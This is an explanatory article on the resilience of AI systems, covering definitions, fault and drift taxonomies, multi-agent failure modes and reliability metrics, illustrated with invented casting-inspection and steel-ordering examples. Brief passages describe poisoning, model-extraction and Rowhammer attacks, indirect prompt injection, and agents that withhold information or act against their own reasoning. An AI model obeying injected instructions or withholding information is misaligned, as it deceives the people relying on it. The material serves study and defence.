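# Resilience of AI systems: taxonomies, models and methods for keeping systems functioning under disruption

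## What it means for an AI system to be resilient

The resilience of an AI system is its ability to absorb a disturbance, keep its essential functions going, recover lost performance in an acceptable time and adapt afterwards. A disturbance is any event or condition that threatens the system's function, such as a hardware fault, an attack, a change in the incoming data or an outage at a supplier. A disruption is the resulting loss of function. "AI system" here includes the trained model, the hardware and services it runs on, the software that connects a language model to outside tools, and the people who step in when the automated parts stop working.

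A factory that makes metal castings might inspect them with a camera above the conveyor, which photographs each casting under a ring of lamps. A neural network, a program that has learned from thousands of labelled photographs what a crack looks like, then accepts or rejects the casting. It normally catches 98 of every 100 defective castings (the figures here are invented). One morning the lamps' power supply partly fails, and the photographs come out dark. The network was not trained on dark photographs and now catches only 60 in 100. No alarm sounds, and the network still returns "accept" or "reject" for each photograph at the usual speed, so the line keeps running and more cracked castings go out to customers. Engineers call a wrong result with no error signal a silent failure.

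After forty minutes, a supervisor notices that the reject bin is emptier than it should be. Following a written procedure, she halves the speed of the line and sends doubtful castings to human inspectors, which raises the catch rate to 90. This planned move to a lower but acceptable level of function is called graceful degradation. Two hours later, an electrician replaces the power supply and the rate returns to 98. The following week, engineers put the lamps on two separate circuits, add an alarm for dark photographs and retrain the network with darkened images. When a circuit fails again in the spring, the catch rate drops to 94 and the alarm sounds within a minute.

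Plotting the catch rate over time gives a resilience curve. It starts level, falls steeply, stays low, climbs partway when the inspectors join in, and returns to its old level after the repair. How far it falls depends mostly on the network and its training, while how long it stays down depends on monitoring, spare parts and the electrician. The improvement becomes visible only after another disturbance, when the two curves can be compared. The choice of what to plot also matters. A manager who plots castings per hour would see a flat line during the forty minutes when defects were escaping, then a fall when the supervisor does the right thing.

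### Robustness, reliability and security

Robustness is a system's ability to withstand a disturbance with little loss of performance and without changing. In the factory, it corresponds to how little performance drops, so it is one part of resilience.

Reliability is the probability that a system performs its specified function for a given time under stated conditions. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), quotes an international definition with the same qualification, "under given conditions". This qualification matters because the inspection network's record under full lighting, even if excellent, doesn't show how the network will perform when the lighting fails.

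According to *Understanding resilience* (2022), an essay from the German Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems (IKS), reliability tends to concern problems inside a system, such as faulty components, whereas resilience concerns changes in its surroundings. A weakness of this distinction is that it depends on where one draws the system's boundary. The lamps are inside if the lighting counts as part of the inspection system and outside if only the camera and the network do, and the cracked castings get through either way. The essay argues more convincingly that robustness, or doing the same thing more rigorously, no longer helps when the surroundings change enough, and the system then has to do something else.

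Security and resilience overlap but are not the same. NIST treats security as the broader concept, which covers resilience as well as avoiding and protecting against attacks. This fits the lamps poorly, because nobody caused them to fail on purpose. If someone copies the network's weights (the numbers it learned in training), security has failed but resilience has not, because the catch rate stays the same.

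### Fault, error and failure

Engineers who work on dependable computing describe what goes wrong as a chain of fault, error and failure, which Algirdas Avižienis, Jean-Claude Laprie and colleagues put into its standard form in 2004. A fault is a cause, an error is the wrong internal state it produces, and a failure is the wrong service that a user sees. In the factory, the broken power supply is the fault. The dark pixel values and the low crack score that the network computes from them are errors. The failure occurs when the system accepts a cracked casting.

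The chain is useful because it shows where a problem can be stopped. If the system has two lamp circuits, one can fail without darkening the photographs, so the fault causes no error. If an alarm holds back any casting whose photograph is too dark, the error still occurs but causes no failure for the customer. The chain also repeats from one level to the next. A failure of the power supply is a fault in the inspection system, and a defective casting that the system misses may become a fault in a pump.

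The chain from fault to error to failure is harder to apply to a trained model. If a conventional program misread dark images, an engineer could in principle find the faulty line of code. The network has no such line, because its arithmetic runs exactly as training left it. One engineer may blame the lamps and another a training set without dark photographs, and the two will order different repairs. The error is also hard to see. Moskalenko, Kharchenko and colleagues (2023), in their review of the field, *Resilience and Resilient Systems of Artificial Intelligence*, note that an attack on a modern neural network cannot be detected by studying the network's parameters and code. It can be detected only from the network's wrong behaviour, and by then the system has often already failed.

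### Where the idea comes from

The word "resilience" began as a legal term in the fifteenth century, according to Fraunhofer IKS, and Francis Bacon later used it for a body's return to its original state after a force has acted on it. Many people still understand it this way. In 1973, the ecologist C. S. Holling instead defined resilience as a system's capacity to absorb change and persist, and called its return to equilibrium after a disturbance "stability". A forest whose insect populations swing wildly for decades may be very resilient despite having little stability. Fraunhofer IKS gives the example of an ant colony in a new habitat, which finds structures that work there instead of rebuilding its old ones. Several engineering definitions now use "resilience" for what Holling called stability.

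Michel Bruneau and colleagues brought the idea into earthquake engineering in 2003. They plotted the quality of a community's infrastructure over time as a line that drops when the earthquake strikes and climbs as crews make repairs. The familiar shape of the resilience curve comes largely from their work. In 2008 Laprie brought the word into dependable computing, defining it as the "persistence of dependability when facing changes". Dependability covers reliability, availability, safety and related properties. As Fraunhofer IKS stresses, he included changes that nobody foresaw, even those that nobody could have foreseen. Designing for such changes is much more demanding than the older discipline was. Engineers can test a system against a list of expected conditions, but the system needs some way to change when it meets conditions that aren't on the list.

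The stages through which a resilient system handles a disturbance come from a 2012 report of the US National Academies on natural disasters, and Moskalenko and colleagues apply them to AI:

1. Plan. Engineers assess the risks, simulate disturbances, remove the weaknesses they know of, install detectors and arrange backups.
2. Absorb. The system takes the blow, ideally through several layers of defence. Where some loss is unavoidable, core functions take priority over the rest, and the system may step down through a series of reduced states that its designers have laid out beforehand.
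3. Recover. The system, or the people who run it, restore the lost function as quickly and cheaply as they can.
4. Adapt. The system changes so as to cope better with future threats.

Moskalenko and colleagues treat detection as part of planning rather than as its own stage, which is reasonable because someone has to install the detector in advance. But the detector's work begins when the disturbance does, and in the factory detection was the weakest point. About three times as many extra defects got through in the forty minutes before anyone noticed as in the two hours that followed. Planning should also account for cost. The review describes an approach called "affordable resilience", in which designers weigh the expense over a system's whole life against the resilience they gain. A second lamp circuit, for example, costs much less than a standing crew of inspectors.

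### What the current definitions require

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) gives two different definitions of resilience a few lines apart. Under the first, adapted from the international vocabulary ISO/IEC TS 5723 (2022), an AI system is resilient if it can withstand unexpected adverse events or changes, or if it can maintain its functions and structure through change and "degrade safely and gracefully when this is necessary". A system that permanently lost half its function would satisfy this definition. The second defines resilience solely as recovery, "the ability to return to normal function after an unexpected adverse event". Neither sets a time limit. NIST is revising the framework, but the changes it has announced, at the request of the White House, concern references to misinformation, diversity and climate change, so the wording on resilience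 may well survive.

NIST's general glossary contains several more definitions, written for information systems of all kinds. Eigner, Eresheim and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Resilient Artificial Intelligence*, combined them into a more demanding one: a resilient system prepares for disruptive events, withstands and adapts to them while keeping its essential capabilities, and then recovers full capability "in a time frame consistent with mission needs". "Adapts" here means coping during the disruption, not making lasting changes as in the National Academies' final stage. Eigner and colleagues also hold that no AI system is resilient if people fundamentally mistrust its use, but they use the narrower, technical sense.

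ISO/IEC 22989, the international standard on AI concepts and terminology, defines resilience most narrowly, as the ability to return to an operational condition quickly after an incident. It treats resistance separately, as robustness.

By contrast, the European Union's AI Act puts little emphasis on recovery. Its Article 15 covers high-risk systems, the class that the Act regulates most heavily short of a ban. In the original wording, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems must be "as resilient as possible" regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies in the system or its environment. Backup and fail-safe plans are optional, and the word "recover" does not appear. The closest the article comes to recovery is its requirement that providers' measures against attacks include, "where appropriate", ways to detect, respond to and resolve them.

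| Definition | Resist the disturbance? | Recover afterwards? | Adapt for next time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, "withstand" wording | Yes, or degrade gracefully | No | No |
| NIST, "return to normal" wording | No | Yes, with no time limit | No |
| Eigner and colleagues | Yes | Yes, in the time the mission allows | No |
| ISO/IEC 22989 | No (a matter of robustness) | Yes, quickly | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Yes | No express duty after faults; "resolve" attacks where appropriate | No |
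| National Academies' stages | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Article 15 arguably requires recovery by implication, because high-risk systems must perform consistently throughout their lifecycle and one that stays broken for a month would hardly do so. But this implied requirement includes no recovery time that anyone could check. The benchmarks the Commission has to encourage are for accuracy and robustness, with a catch-all phrase for other performance metrics.

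The duty does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, set two starting dates for the high-risk requirements. They apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in the Act's Annex III, such as remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to the systems under Annex I, which the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* describes as high-risk AI embedded in regulated products.

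The factory camera might not be subject to them at all. An AI system counts as a safety component only if its provider intends it to prevent or mitigate risks to people or property, and the European Union explains in the regulation's preamble that this excludes "non-safety related aspects for quality control operations". A camera that rejects castings for cosmetic scratches would therefore be exempt, but one whose provider intends it to keep cracked brake parts off the road might not be.

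### Robustness under the name of resilience

Researchers have used the word more loosely than the standards bodies have. Moskalenko and colleagues found that the few recent studies to mention the resilience of AI mostly use the term for just one of its properties, against one kind of threat. One paper in their review equates resilience with robustness to adversarial attacks, which subtly alter inputs to make a model err. Another equates it with robustness to fault injection, the deliberate introduction of faults in a test. Two more propose ways to estimate resilience, but measure only how much disturbance a system absorbs, not how fast it recovers. A study of concept drift, in which the relation between inputs and right answers shifts over time, compared learning algorithms only by how fast they recovered.

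These examples don't show how common the habit is, and the review dates from March 2023, so it doesn't cover later work on AI agents. But the habit is easy to recognise. Eigner and colleagues include timely recovery in their definition, but their survey of techniques deals mostly with ways to attack models and ways to train models that resist. A likely reason is that robustness is easier to test. Researchers can alter the inputs, run the model and count the mistakes, whereas testing recovery requires a running system and a way to measure how long it takes to recover.

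The convenience has a price. Suppose that two factories each produce ten defective castings an hour, and the lamps fail in both. In one, the network copes well with dim light. Its catch rate falls only from 98 to 90 in 100, but nobody is monitoring it, and it stays at 90 for a hundred hours. In the other the rate plunges to 58, an alarm sounds, and a technician has a spare lamp burning within half an hour. The robust system lets through 80 more defective castings than usual and the fragile one lets through 2. A test that dims the lights and records accuracy would put them in the wrong order. (If the castings are brake parts, and a single miss can kill, one might still care a great deal about the depth of the fall.)

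## How taxonomies classify disturbances, failures and recovery

A resilience taxonomy classifies what can go wrong with a system, how the problem shows, and how to deal with it. The classification affects how people respond to an incident. For example, a company that files an incident under "hardware fault" will order a new memory module, when it would have called its security staff had it filed the same incident under "attack". The 2023 taxonomy by Moskalenko and colleagues, designed specifically for AI systems, has six branches: threats, phases, principles, properties, indicators and tools. Other researchers divide the subject by the origin of a fault, by its symptoms, or by what people mean by "resilience". Two invented incidents help to compare the schemes.

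One example of a disturbance is a flipped bit in the memory that holds a neural network's weights. Suppose a weight is 0.5, stored in the standard 32-bit format. If the lowest bit flips, the weight changes by about 0.00000006, which is too little to notice. If the highest bit of the exponent flips, the part that sets the number's scale, the weight becomes about 1.7 × 10³⁸, far larger than anything the network adds to it.

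In the other, an AI agent (a language model run in a loop that calls software tools to carry out a task) buys steel for a foundry. It uses a stock-keeping tool to check how much steel is left. The foundry has 14 tonnes, but the tool reads a week-old copy of the database and returns 40. That figure is plausible, so the agent orders nothing, and a few days later the foundry runs out.

### Sorting by cause

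Moskalenko and colleagues classify threats as drift, faults or adversarial attacks. Drift is a change over time in the data a model receives, or in the relation between its inputs and the right outputs. The definitions of drift's subtypes use probabilities such as P(y | x), the probability that y is the right answer given input x.

- Real concept drift is a change in P(y | x). The same photograph of a casting now deserves a different verdict, perhaps because the customer has stopped accepting hairline marks. In full drift the right answer changes for every input, and in subconcept drift only for some.
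- Covariate shift is a change in P(x) while P(y | x) stays the same. The foundry starts casting larger parts, but a crack is still a crack. This subtype includes inputs unlike anything in the training data, which engineers call out-of-distribution, and new kinds of input, such as readings from a newly fitted sensor.
- Prior-probability shift is a change in P(y), the overall share of each answer. A worn mould might raise the share of defective castings. The arrival of a new class of defect belongs here too, as do the disappearance, merging and splitting of old classes.

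The formulas don't cleanly separate the subtypes. Suppose a dark line appears on 90% of defective castings and 5% of sound ones. When 2% of all castings are defective, Bayes' rule gives a casting with a line a 27% chance of being defective. If the worn mould raises the share of defects to 20%, that chance becomes 82%. The line still appears at the same rates on defective and sound castings, but the change in P(y) has also changed P(y | x), so the case also meets the definition of real concept drift. Moskalenko and colleagues acknowledge a related overlap, in that P(x) and P(y | x) often change together in practice.

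The review also sorts drift by its timing. Abrupt drift replaces an old relation at once, causing a sudden drop in performance. In gradual drift, the old and new relations overlap for a while before the new one settles. Incremental drift removes the old relation permanently. In recurring drift, an old relation returns after a long absence, as with the yearly slump in sales of winter clothes. A blip is so brief that researchers usually treat it as an outlier. Retraining a model after a blip would fit it to conditions that no longer hold.

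The review sorts faults into four groups: physical faults in the hardware, design faults that people make while building the system, interaction faults caused by external influences, and faults from software ageing. Its closing summary lists only the first three. The shorter list is arguably better, because Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004), in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, trace ageing to mistakes in development, such as a program that never releases the memory it has used.

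Taxonomies also classify hardware faults by how long they last. A permanent fault remains, as when damage leaves a line on a chip stuck at 1. A transient fault goes away by itself, and according to Moskalenko and colleagues, the vast majority of faults in modern digital hardware are transient. Intermittent faults, which are transient faults that keep coming back, usually mean that a device is running under extreme or unstable conditions. They are harder to detect than permanent faults.

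Adversarial attacks follow one of three strategies. In evasion, the attacker alters an input so that a trained model produces a wrong output. In poisoning, the attacker corrupts the training data or the learning process. In an oracle attack, the attacker queries the model through its ordinary interface to build a working copy, reconstruct training data, or find out whether a particular record was in that data. The review also sorts attacks by aim (making the system unavailable, causing wrong decisions, or obtaining private information) and by what the attacker knows. It rates attacks that need only the public interface as the greatest threat in practice.

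Attackers can deliberately make these classes hard to tell apart. If they feed a continually learning model false data that imitates drift, the model adapts to a change that never happened. The review holds that existing drift detectors cannot distinguish such data from real drift. A flipped bit is also ambiguous, because the damaged weight looks the same whatever caused it. A cosmic ray can flip a bit, which is a transient physical fault, but so can an attacker using Rowhammer, a technique in which a program accesses one region of memory so rapidly that a bit flips in the region next to it. Moskalenko and colleagues describe Rowhammer in their discussion of faults, but they count fault injection among the adversarial attacks in their conclusion.

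Avižienis and colleagues treat an attack as one kind of fault, so their scheme doesn't require a choice between the two. They describe each fault from eight viewpoints, each with two possible values. The table applies these viewpoints to both versions of the flipped bit and to the steel figure, with the stock-keeping tool counted as an outside supplier.

| Viewpoint | Values | Cosmic-ray flip | Rowhammer flip | Wrong steel figure |
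|---|---|---|---|---|
| When it arises | Development or use | Use | Use | Use |
| System boundary | Internal or external | External | External | External |
| Cause | Natural or human-made | Natural | Human-made | Human-made |
| Dimension | Hardware or software | Hardware | Hardware | Software |
| Objective | Malicious or not | Does not apply | Malicious | Not malicious |
| Intent | Deliberate or not | Does not apply | Does not apply | Probably not deliberate |
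| Capability | Accident or incompetence | Does not apply | Does not apply | Either |
| Persistence | Permanent or transient | Transient | Transient | Transient, if the copy refreshes itself |

Eight viewpoints would allow 256 combinations, but Avižienis and colleagues keep 31 likely ones, since many of the others make no sense. Natural faults, for example, cannot be intentional. The two bit flips are classified differently only where the events themselves differ, which is an advantage over a single label. The paper's closest example to Rowhammer is someone heating memory chips with a hairdryer to get past a security check, which it classifies as a hardware fault. An engineer might hesitate to call Rowhammer a hardware fault, because the attacker only runs a program.

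A bit flipped by a particle is still hard to classify by persistence. The particle is gone in an instant, but the wrong weight stays until someone reloads the model. Distinguishing faults from errors resolves this, because the wrong weight is an error that remains after the fault has passed. Avižienis and colleagues call an undetected error latent, and this one may stay latent for months if the network rarely uses that weight.

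The steel figure is harder to classify. Moskalenko and colleagues list data errors alongside drift, but they also trace missing data to faults in the software and hardware that collect, transmit or store it. If an intruder had altered the figure, it would also be an attack. For Avižienis and colleagues, the classification depends on where the system's boundary is drawn. The foundry would call it an external fault that arose in use, while the people who maintain the tool would call it a development fault inside the tool, perhaps an update routine that someone forgot to schedule. Both are correct about their own system, but only the maintainers can repair the fault.

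### Sorting by symptom

Users meet the failure before anyone knows the fault. Avižienis and colleagues therefore classify failures separately, from four viewpoints:

- Domain. Either the content of the service is wrong or its timing is. If both are wrong, the system has halted or is behaving erratically.
- Detectability. The system signals the failure to its users or it does not.
- Consistency. All users see the same wrong service, or different users see different things.
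- Consequences. These range from minor, where the harm is similar in cost to the benefit of correct service, to catastrophic, where the harm is orders of magnitude greater.

The steel figure is a content failure, delivered on time and without a signal. In the casting factory's terms it is a silent failure, but Avižienis and colleagues use "silent failure" for a system that delivers nothing, and call a wrong result without a warning "unsignaled". The two senses are nearly opposite in practice, because a monitor can count missing messages but nothing obvious marks the number 40 as wrong. Some designers even try to build components that fail only by delivering nothing. An inconsistency might help the foundry if a production planner sees 14 in the up-to-date database while the agent sees 40, since someone could then compare the two.

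The flipped bit can cause several of these failures. A weight of 1.7 × 10³⁸ will probably make the network's calculations overflow, and the program may then crash or return a value that is not a number. A flip in a middle bit may change only how the network classifies a few borderline castings.

Researchers who study AI agents have also begun with symptoms. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which covers systems in which several language-model agents divide a task. The conference version bases the taxonomy on a close reading of 150 traces, or records of agents at work. The accompanying dataset holds more than 1,600 annotated traces from seven software frameworks.

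MAST groups 14 failure modes into three categories. Faults of system design include disobeying the task specification, repeating steps and losing the conversation history. Misalignment between agents includes cases where an agent withholds information, ignores another agent's input or acts in a way that doesn't match its own reasoning. The third category is failure to verify the result properly.

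The annotators agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.88. Kappa is 0 when two people agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. If chance alone produced agreement half the time, a kappa of 0.88 would mean they agreed in 94 cases out of 100. This is good evidence that different people can apply the labels consistently. It doesn't show that the labels cover everything, and Cemri and colleagues don't claim they do.

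None of the 14 modes covers a faulty tool. An annotator reading the trace of the steel order would probably mark a failure of verification, because no agent checked the figure. That label is fair only if the agents had a second source to check against. If they had only the one tool, they could not have made the check, and the stale database still goes uncounted. The flipped bit would go uncounted too. If the damaged model started repeating steps, the annotator would record "step repetition", which does not show that the cause was a memory chip.

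*LumiMAS* (2025), which presents a monitoring framework for multi-agent systems, illustrates how loosely causes and MAST modes correspond. It links hallucination, a model's tendency to invent things, to three modes. It links indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read, to five. The task derailment mode can result from hallucination, indirect prompt injection, direct prompt injection, or poisoning of the agents' memory, so an engineer who knew only that the task had derailed would have four quite different repairs to consider.

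MAST's modes are open to interpretation. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) examines three cases in which agents jointly estimated a probability. Two fit MAST well. In one, pressure to agree suppressed a correct minority view, and in the other, later agents accepted weak evidence from earlier ones without checking it. In the third case, agents seeking consensus settled near a midpoint, which did not match any mode cleanly. The paper assigns this case to mode 2.4 as the nearest and describes that mode as agents interpreting the same target differently, whereas *LumiMAS* defines it as withholding information.

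A multi-agent system can also fail in ways that its members would not on their own. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) explains that interaction can make familiar failures more or less common and can also create new ones. The steel figure could easily spread as a familiar failure made more common by interaction. If the buying agent passes 40 to a planning agent, which passes it to a scheduling agent, three agents agree on the number although only one asked for it.

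The list of failure modes also depends on how the agents are connected. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) covers agents that work for separate people or organisations and keep private information from one another. It matches each of its modes to the nearest one in MAST, but some have no counterpart because they arise only with separate employers, private information or an isolated physical workspace. Three MAST modes (step repetition, loss of conversation history and conversation reset) do not apply when each agent holds its own context.

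### Sorting by what happens next

MAST has no classes for recovery. Moskalenko and colleagues give recovery a full sequence, dividing the four stages of planning, absorption, recovery and adaptation into seven phases. The examples below apply them to the flipped bit:

1. Forecast. The system or its operators pick up early symptoms, such as a rising count of corrected memory errors.
2. Degradation prevention. The system absorbs a known kind of disturbance with the means it already has. A network trained to tolerate a few wrong weights carries on as before.
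3. Detection. A check on the stored weights reveals that one has changed, and ideally what kind of disturbance changed it.
4. Response. Where some loss is unavoidable, the system shifts resources or puts its most important decisions first.
5. Recovery. Somebody reloads the weights and performance returns to its old level.
6. Adaptation. The system adjusts to the effects of the disturbance, for example through retraining that makes it depend less on any single weight.
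7. Evolution. The system or its engineers look for changes in architecture and parameters that suit the new conditions better.

Detection is now a separate phase. It comes after prevention because a robust system can absorb a familiar disturbance without identifying it. The distinction between adaptation and evolution is slight. One trigger for evolution is a fault that the current configuration does not provide for.

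Recovery gets less attention than its place in the sequence of phases suggests. In discussing methods, the review treats recovery together with adaptation, and all three approaches it describes are forms of learning. These approaches suit drift, but the fastest recovery from some other disruptions involves no learning. After a bit flip, it is to load a clean copy of the weights, and after the steel shortage, it is to refresh the database and place the order.

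Avižienis and colleagues divide the remedies differently, into preventing faults, tolerating them, removing them and forecasting them. They count changes made to suit new conditions as a kind of maintenance. Maintenance differs from fault tolerance in that it involves an outside agent, so the classification again depends on where the system's boundary is drawn. An electrician who replaces a power supply is doing maintenance if the system is the lamps, but the same repair is fault tolerance if the system is the whole factory, including the electrician.

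Woods (2015), a systems engineer at Ohio State University, starts further back, with the uses of the word "resilience" itself. In *Four concepts for resilience and the implications for the future of resilience engineering*, he finds four ideas behind it:

- Rebound is the return to equilibrium after a trauma.
- Robustness, which many people treat as a synonym for resilience, is in the words of the Energy Academic Group's *Practical Applications of Woods' Four Resilience Concepts* the ability to "continue to function as intended".
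- Graceful extensibility is the opposite of brittleness. A system has it if it can stretch when a surprise challenges its boundaries.
- Sustained adaptability belongs to networks whose architecture lets them keep adapting to future surprises as conditions change.

Graceful extensibility, unlike graceful degradation, matters when events go beyond what the designers planned for. *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (Woods, 2018) treats it as a kind of adaptive capacity distinct from both rebound and the absorption of a wider range of disturbances. The foundry shows it if, when the steel runs out, the staff borrow a load from a neighbouring works and rearrange the week's orders around it. No phase in the 2023 taxonomy quite matches this. "Response" is the closest, but it consists of moving existing resources around, and "evolution" is a search for lasting changes.

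Moskalenko and colleagues treat robustness and recovery as successive phases that a single system passes through. Woods thinks each of his concepts sets a different research agenda. The two views are compatible, since researchers can study the phases one at a time.

### Principles, properties and the hypothesis behind them

The rest of the 2023 taxonomy concerns how to build and judge a resilient system. Its ten principles are proactivity, diversity, redundancy, fault tolerance, adversarial robustness, defence in depth, graceful degradation, adaptability, the plasticity–stability trade-off and evaluability. Several are familiar from other kinds of engineering, such as diversity, which means building several versions of a component, say with different architectures or training data, and letting them vote. The plasticity–stability trade-off is particular to machines that learn, because a model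 that changes quickly enough to keep up with new data tends to forget what it learned earlier. "Evaluability" is probably a slip for "evolvability", since the definition concerns the possibility of making structural changes, not measurement.

The ten properties are ability to recover, rapidity, resourcefulness, reliability, robustness, security, high confidence, maintainability, survivability and performance. Moskalenko and colleagues regard most of them as self-explanatory, though "high confidence" is unclear without a definition. The five indicators are rapidity, robustness, redundancy, resourcefulness and an integral indicator that combines how well a system withstands a disturbance with how fast it recovers. Three of the five are also properties, and redundancy is also a principle. The branches therefore overlap, and a team that fills in all of them will record some facts two or three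 times.

The tools include methods for assessing resilience, countermeasures against each class of threat, techniques that help a model learn new tasks quickly, and ways to reconfigure a model to suit its performance needs or resources. The countermeasures include cleaning and encrypting training data, detecting drift, and masking faulty weights.

Moskalenko and colleagues use the taxonomy to support a broader hypothesis, that AI systems are potentially resilient "naturally", given a suitable architecture and training, whereas traditional systems need additional mechanisms. The idea has some appeal because a neural network can store what it has learned across many weights, and so survive the loss of a few, and because it can learn from new data, unlike a traditional program such as payroll software. The review's abstract describes this potential as confirmed, but its detailed answer is more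 cautious. It concludes that full resilience is "potentially" possible because methods exist for absorption, graceful degradation, recovery, adaptation and evolution. However, every method has drawbacks, some cannot be combined, and researchers have hardly studied how well the combinations work.

Taken literally, the hypothesis fits poorly with the review's own tools, since encryption, duplicate components and a hash check on the stored weights are additional mechanisms of the kind traditional systems use. Training may help a network tolerate a flipped weight, but restoring the original value requires a stored copy. Training also cannot give the buying agent the true stock of steel when its only source returns 40. The review leaves conventional software fault tolerance and cyber defence out of its detailed comparison, so it cannot show that architecture and training would replace them. A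 weaker claim, that architecture and training can supply much of the absorption and adaptation, is easier to defend.

### The two cases compared

| Scheme | Flipped memory bit | Wrong steel figure |
|---|---|---|
| Moskalenko and colleagues, threats | Transient physical fault; also an attack if someone caused it | Data error, which could count as drift or as a fault; an attack if someone planted it |
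| Avižienis and colleagues, faults | External hardware fault in use, natural or malicious | External fault in use for the foundry; development fault for the tool's maintainers |
| Avižienis and colleagues, failures | Wrong content without a signal, or a halt if the program crashes | Wrong content without a signal |
| Woods | Robustness if the output hardly changes; rebound once someone reloads the weights | Robustness if a safety margin covers the gap; graceful extensibility if staff find a way round the shortage |
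| MAST | No class for the cause; a symptom such as step repetition if the model runs agents | No class for the tool; a failure to verify |

The two schemes that sort causes classify the flipped bit almost identically, differing only on whether malice makes it a separate class of threat. The schemes other than MAST also distinguish the ability to keep functioning from the ability to recover, though under various names. There is much less agreement on how to classify the steel figure. Avižienis and colleagues come closest to a usable description, because in their scheme one component's failure can become the next component's fault, which is how the wrong number travelled from the database to the furnace. Their paper is more than two decades old and does not cover language models.

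### What falls outside the schemes

Suppose the company hosting the buying agent's language model goes offline for three hours. The 2023 taxonomy has no class named for this. The nearest is "interaction fault", or "availability attack" if someone brought the service down on purpose. MAST cannot cover the outage, because agents that aren't running produce no trace to annotate. Avižienis and colleagues classify it better, because they count providers and infrastructure as parts of a system's environment. The outage is then an external fault that results in a halt.

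Moskalenko and colleagues begin with 14 general heuristics for resilient systems, at least four of which concern people: the system should be open to inspection, people should understand the situation when quick judgement is necessary, they should be able to take over from the automation when there is time, and people and system should share a model of each other's intentions. None of these four is among the ten principles for AI. Avižienis and colleagues do include people, but largely as a source of faults. One of their fault classes covers operators who act deliberately and without malice to overcome an unforeseen situation but turn out to be wrong. If the improvisation works, Woods would call it graceful extensibility. As Avižienis and colleagues observe, people often recognise such a decision as a fault only after the failure, so the classification of an operator's action may depend on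 its outcome.

None of the schemes classifies simultaneous disturbances well. Each of the 31 "combined" classes in Avižienis and colleagues' taxonomy describes several attributes of a single fault, although the taxonomy does allow that one fault, such as a burst of radiation, can cause related errors in several components. Moskalenko and colleagues found virtually no studies of two or more types of disturbance together, but they did find signs that defences can interfere with one another. In one study, training on adversarial examples made a network more robust to noisy data but reduced the fault tolerance it had gained from other training. In another, a method of adapting to drift left the model easier to fool with altered inputs. A network that passes one test with flipped weights and another with dim photographs may still fail when both occur together.

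## Where conventional reliability engineering fits AI systems and where it does not

Engineers developed reliability engineering for equipment that wears out and that people can repair. Two averages are basic to it. Mean time between failures (MTBF) is how long a system runs, on average, before it fails, and mean time to repair (MTTR) is how long it then stays out of service. Availability, the share of time in which the system works, follows from them:

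availability = MTBF / (MTBF + MTTR)

Conventional reliability engineering already accounts for fast recovery, because availability depends on repair time as well as on how often a system fails. Suppose the computer running the factory's inspection network fails once every 2,000 running hours and takes four hours to repair. Its availability is 2,000 / 2,004, or 99.8%, which leaves about 17.5 hours of downtime a year. Doubling the mean time between failures would halve the downtime, and so would cutting the repair to two hours.

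The factory could also add redundancy by buying a second computer to take over when the first fails. If the two fail independently, both are down together for about two minutes a year. But if one outage in twenty has a cause that stops both, such as a fault in their shared power feed, these outages alone add up to about 52 minutes a year. Engineers call this common-cause failure, in which one cause makes several components fail.

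In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), another standard tool, a team lists each component, the ways it can fail and what each failure would do to the whole system. An entry for the lamps might read "power supply loses half its output, photographs come out dark, network accepts cracked castings", and could have justified an alarm before the incident instead of after it. *Developing a Quantitative Resiliency Approach* (Paglioni, Troxell and colleagues, 2026) traces FMEA and related numerical methods to the idea that component failures spread to produce effects at system level. That idea works for lamps and servers but works badly inside a neural network, which can accept a cracked casting even though no component has failed.

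These tools depend on five assumptions:

| Assumption | Chips and servers | Trained models |
|---|---|---|
| A specification settles what counts as failure | Largely holds | Holds where someone can check the output, as with code that must pass tests; weak for judgements |
| Someone notices each failure | Holds for crashes, not for every flipped bit | Often fails |
| The failure rate is stable | Roughly holds between early defects and wear | Holds only while the inputs stay similar |
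| Repair restores the earlier state | Holds for replaced parts | Holds for reloaded weights, but the earlier state may be the problem |
| Copies fail independently | Largely holds for wear, not for shared power or design | Fails for copies of one model and holds only partly for different models |

### What counts as a failure, and whether anyone notices

A memory chip has clearly failed if it returns 0 where a program stored 1. A neural network that inspects photographs for cracks has no comparable definition of failure, because nobody could write down a rule for what counts as "cracked". Engineers trained the network on labelled photographs instead, so the labels have to serve as the specification. If two inspectors disagree about whether a hairline mark is a crack, the network's failure rate depends on whose label is used.

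The same difficulty affects tests of language models. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models to judge, among other things, whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each item, and the majority label counted as correct. If people split 51 to 49 on an item, a model that agreed with the 49 was marked wrong. Kohli drew a third of the items from those on which people disagreed most. The models' error rates on the main dataset, 28% to 36%, therefore partly reflect disagreement among people.

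Even a clear failure enters the statistics only if someone notices it. The factory's camera and computer kept running while the photographs were dark, so a crash log would have shown 100% availability. A maintenance log that started when the supervisor noticed the dark photographs would have shown a two-hour repair, although the disruption lasted two hours and forty minutes. A factory that removes its alarms will record fewer failures and so a longer mean time between failures.

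### Whether the failure rate is stable

Hardware failure rates tend to follow a bathtub curve. They are high at first, while manufacturing defects show up, then roughly constant for years, and finally rise as parts wear out. The roughly constant rate in the middle period makes a single figure for mean time between failures (MTBF) useful, and operators of large training clusters plan around such figures.

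A trained network doesn't wear out, since its weights stay the same, but its error rate depends on its inputs. Suppose a network that inspects castings misses 2% of defective ones in good light and 40% in the dark. If 1% of defective castings are inspected in the dark, it misses 2.4% overall. If 5% are, it misses 3.9%. Software engineers call the mix of conditions that a program meets in use its operational profile, and a failure rate measured under one profile doesn't apply under another.

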